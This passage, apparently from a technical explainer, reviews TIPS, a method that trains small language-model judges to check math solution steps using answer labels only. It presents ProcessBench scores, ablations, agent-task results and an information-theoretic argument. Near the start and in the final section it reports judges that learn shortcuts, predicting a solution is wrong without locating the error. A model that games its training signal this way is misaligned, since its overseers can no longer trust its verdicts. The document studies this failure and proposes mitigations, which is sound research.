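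Suppose there are 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the correct verdict before the judge reasons, as there are when a first impression is right about 68% of the time. Suppose also that the judge's final verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and that knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

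Suppose a shortcut, such as the solution's length, makes the first impression right 89% of the time. The first term then falls to 0.5 and the sum to −0.07. Information can't be negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. The judge might still check the steps, but it could get most verdicts right without doing so.

The ProcessBench figures give a rough estimate of the last term. On MATH, 94 of the 594 flawed solutions still reach the right answer. A judge that knew only whether a solution contained a wrong step would have 0.37 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer was right. The uncertainty is 0.11 bits for GSM8K and 0.70 for Omni-MATH. These are upper limits, since knowing which step is wrong would reduce the uncertainty. Replacing 0.1 with 0.37 in the first example shrinks the guarantee from 0.33 bits to 0.06, and using 0.70 eliminates it.

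The inequality guarantees at most one bit of information, the most a right-or-wrong verdict can carry, which is far less than it takes to locate the first mistake among ten steps. Reasoning that consisted only of the words "this solution is wrong" could satisfy the inequality, because it reveals that some step is probably wrong.

There is also a problem with the first term, H(D|R). Entropy measures missing information, not the difficulty of a calculation. The problem and the solution together determine whether an answer is right, so if the model's internal state preserves their full text, H(D|R) is zero, however hard the checking is. Fan and colleagues assume that it is above zero because a model can't work out the verdict in a single pass, but that is a limit on computation. The inequality is best read as an explanation of why the method might work, and the evidence for the method comes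 from the experiments.

### Results with 3,200 labels

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems, in a single pass through the data. The Thinking version writes long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version writes less. They also trained the Instruct version with three earlier methods: AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM, which derive step scores from answer labels, and Ding and colleagues' SCAN, which uses sampled step labels.

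| Model | Labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 answer labels | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 answer labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AutoPSV | 197,000 answer labels | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 answer labels | 41.5 |
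| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN | Sampled step labels | 61.7 |

With only 3,200 labels, AutoPSV scored 28.6 and ImplicitPRM scored 26.7. The best TIPS judge also beat Qwen's 72-billion-parameter process reward model (78.3) and an untrained GPT-5.4 (79.4), but not OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini (87.9).

The earlier methods did worse than the same model without training. They turn the language model into a scorer that writes no reasoning, so keeping the written reasoning accounts for much of TIPS's advantage over them. Comparing each judge before and after training is more informative, and the gains there were 24.9 and 13.9 points.

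Part of the larger gain may come from learning what the test requires rather than from checking mathematics better. Before training, the Thinking version scored 52.1 on the grade-school problems and 70.1 on the harder MATH problems, which is strange for a model that can solve most AIME problems. It may have formatted its output badly or treated harmless omissions as errors. TIPS raised the grade-school score to 89.5.

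The trained judge was only slightly better than the untrained Thinking version at choosing answers. When picking the best of eight solutions, it averaged 73.3% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for the untrained model and 67.8% for a majority vote. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. The untrained model could evidently tell many good solutions from bad ones, even though it was poor at identifying the first wrong step.

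Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the Instruct judge's assessments of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The judge located the first error correctly in 47 cases but gave an inaccurate reason in nine of them, so 38 of the 60 assessments (63%) were fully correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 51% to 74%.

### Training without written reasoning

To test whether the reasoning mattered, Fan and colleagues had the Instruct version output its step labels and verdict immediately.

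| | With written reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 before training | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Change in F1 | +13.9 | +0.7 |
| Change in verdict accuracy | +17.6 | −5.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 1,829 | 48 |

Removing the reasoning eliminated 95% of the gain in step checking. One likely cause is that rewarding the verdict can reinforce good checking only if the judge checks the steps in the tokens that training adjusts.

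A second cause is that the label-only judge's outputs were almost deterministic, with an entropy of 0.002 compared with 0.31 for the reasoning judge. That left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. The experiment shows that TIPS needs written reasoning in practice, but it can't separate the value of the reasoning itself from the value of having different attempts to compare.

### Whether the judge simply became better at mathematics

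A judge might find more errors because training has made it better at solving problems. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect this in *Is PRM Necessary?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems but not to judge solutions, and its ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models with no special training on step labels, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on the same benchmark.

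The same study compared how well models judged solutions to problems they could and couldn't solve. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of the ProcessBench solutions to problems it could solve, and 69% of the others. For the weaker Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. Some of the difference within each model must reflect difficulty, since harder problems make both solving and judging more difficult.

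Fan and colleagues address the question in an appendix. They tested several models on the 2026 AIME and HMMT competitions, with four attempts at each problem. As a control, they trained the Instruct version with ordinary reinforcement learning on problem solving.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| With problem-solving training | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
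| With TIPS | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 33.3% | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.3 |
| With TIPS | 80.8% | 54.6% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7% | 74.2% | 80.3 |

TIPS raised the Instruct version's step checking by 13.9 points without improving its problem solving. The Thinking version solved slightly more problems, but its gain on AIME was one extra success in 120 attempts. Better problem solving therefore doesn't explain the results.

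The control is less convincing than it looks because problem-solving training barely changed the model's ability. It raised the AIME score by three successes in 120 attempts and lowered the HMMT score. The run therefore doesn't test how better solving would affect the model's judging. GooseReason, another 4-billion-parameter model, was stronger than the Instruct version on AIME and also better at finding errors, which fits Feng and colleagues' results.

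More plausibly, TIPS teaches a model to use skills it already has. The untrained Thinking version solved far more problems than the Instruct version but was slightly worse at finding errors, which resembles the solve-to-judge gap that Sun and colleagues measured. The amount of training data also supports this explanation, since 3,200 labels at one bit each contain at most 400 bytes of information. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics, but it could be enough to change how the model judges.

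Fan and colleagues don't report a run with random rewards. Training on random rewards can also bring out existing skills, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the labels being right. They saw gains in other model families, including Llama and SmolLM, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Qwen.

### Smaller gains on agent tasks

TIPS helped less with judging AI agents, which are models that use tools over many turns to carry out tasks. Fan and colleagues trained the judge on 2,905 records of agents' work and measured how often it identified the first mistake.

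| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but got 3.2 points worse on HotpotQA. The training and test records also came from the same four benchmarks. The team removed training tasks whose wording closely matched a test task, but the results are still weak evidence of how the judges would do on unfamiliar kinds of work.

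Fan and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's success depends less directly on each step. An agent can open a useless web page and still find the answer, or take only sensible steps and fail because it stopped before it had enough evidence. In the inequality, H(D|Y,R) is large, so a judge can learn a lot about success without learning which steps were wrong.

### When verdicts improve and step checking decays

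The clearest failure came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts improved quickly during training, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. In a version of the same model that had first been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, both the verdicts and the ProcessBench score improved and then levelled off.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model learned to predict that a solution was wrong without working out where the error was. This resembles the decay of reasons that the Qwen team found in judges of preferences, but Fan and colleagues used objective labels. Reliable labels alone evidently don't prevent this decay if a judge can predict them without careful checking.

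*RL Tango* trained a judge from the same family and did not report such a decline. It may have helped that its format reward required a justification for each step, and that its solver kept improving, so the judge always had new kinds of solution to assess. When *RL Tango* kept the solver fixed in the last-letter task, the judge soon stopped improving, although its step checking did not collapse.

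To avoid the decline, Fan and colleagues recommend starting with a model that already reasons well step by step. They also suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start to shorten, and report that this reduced the decline in their experiments.
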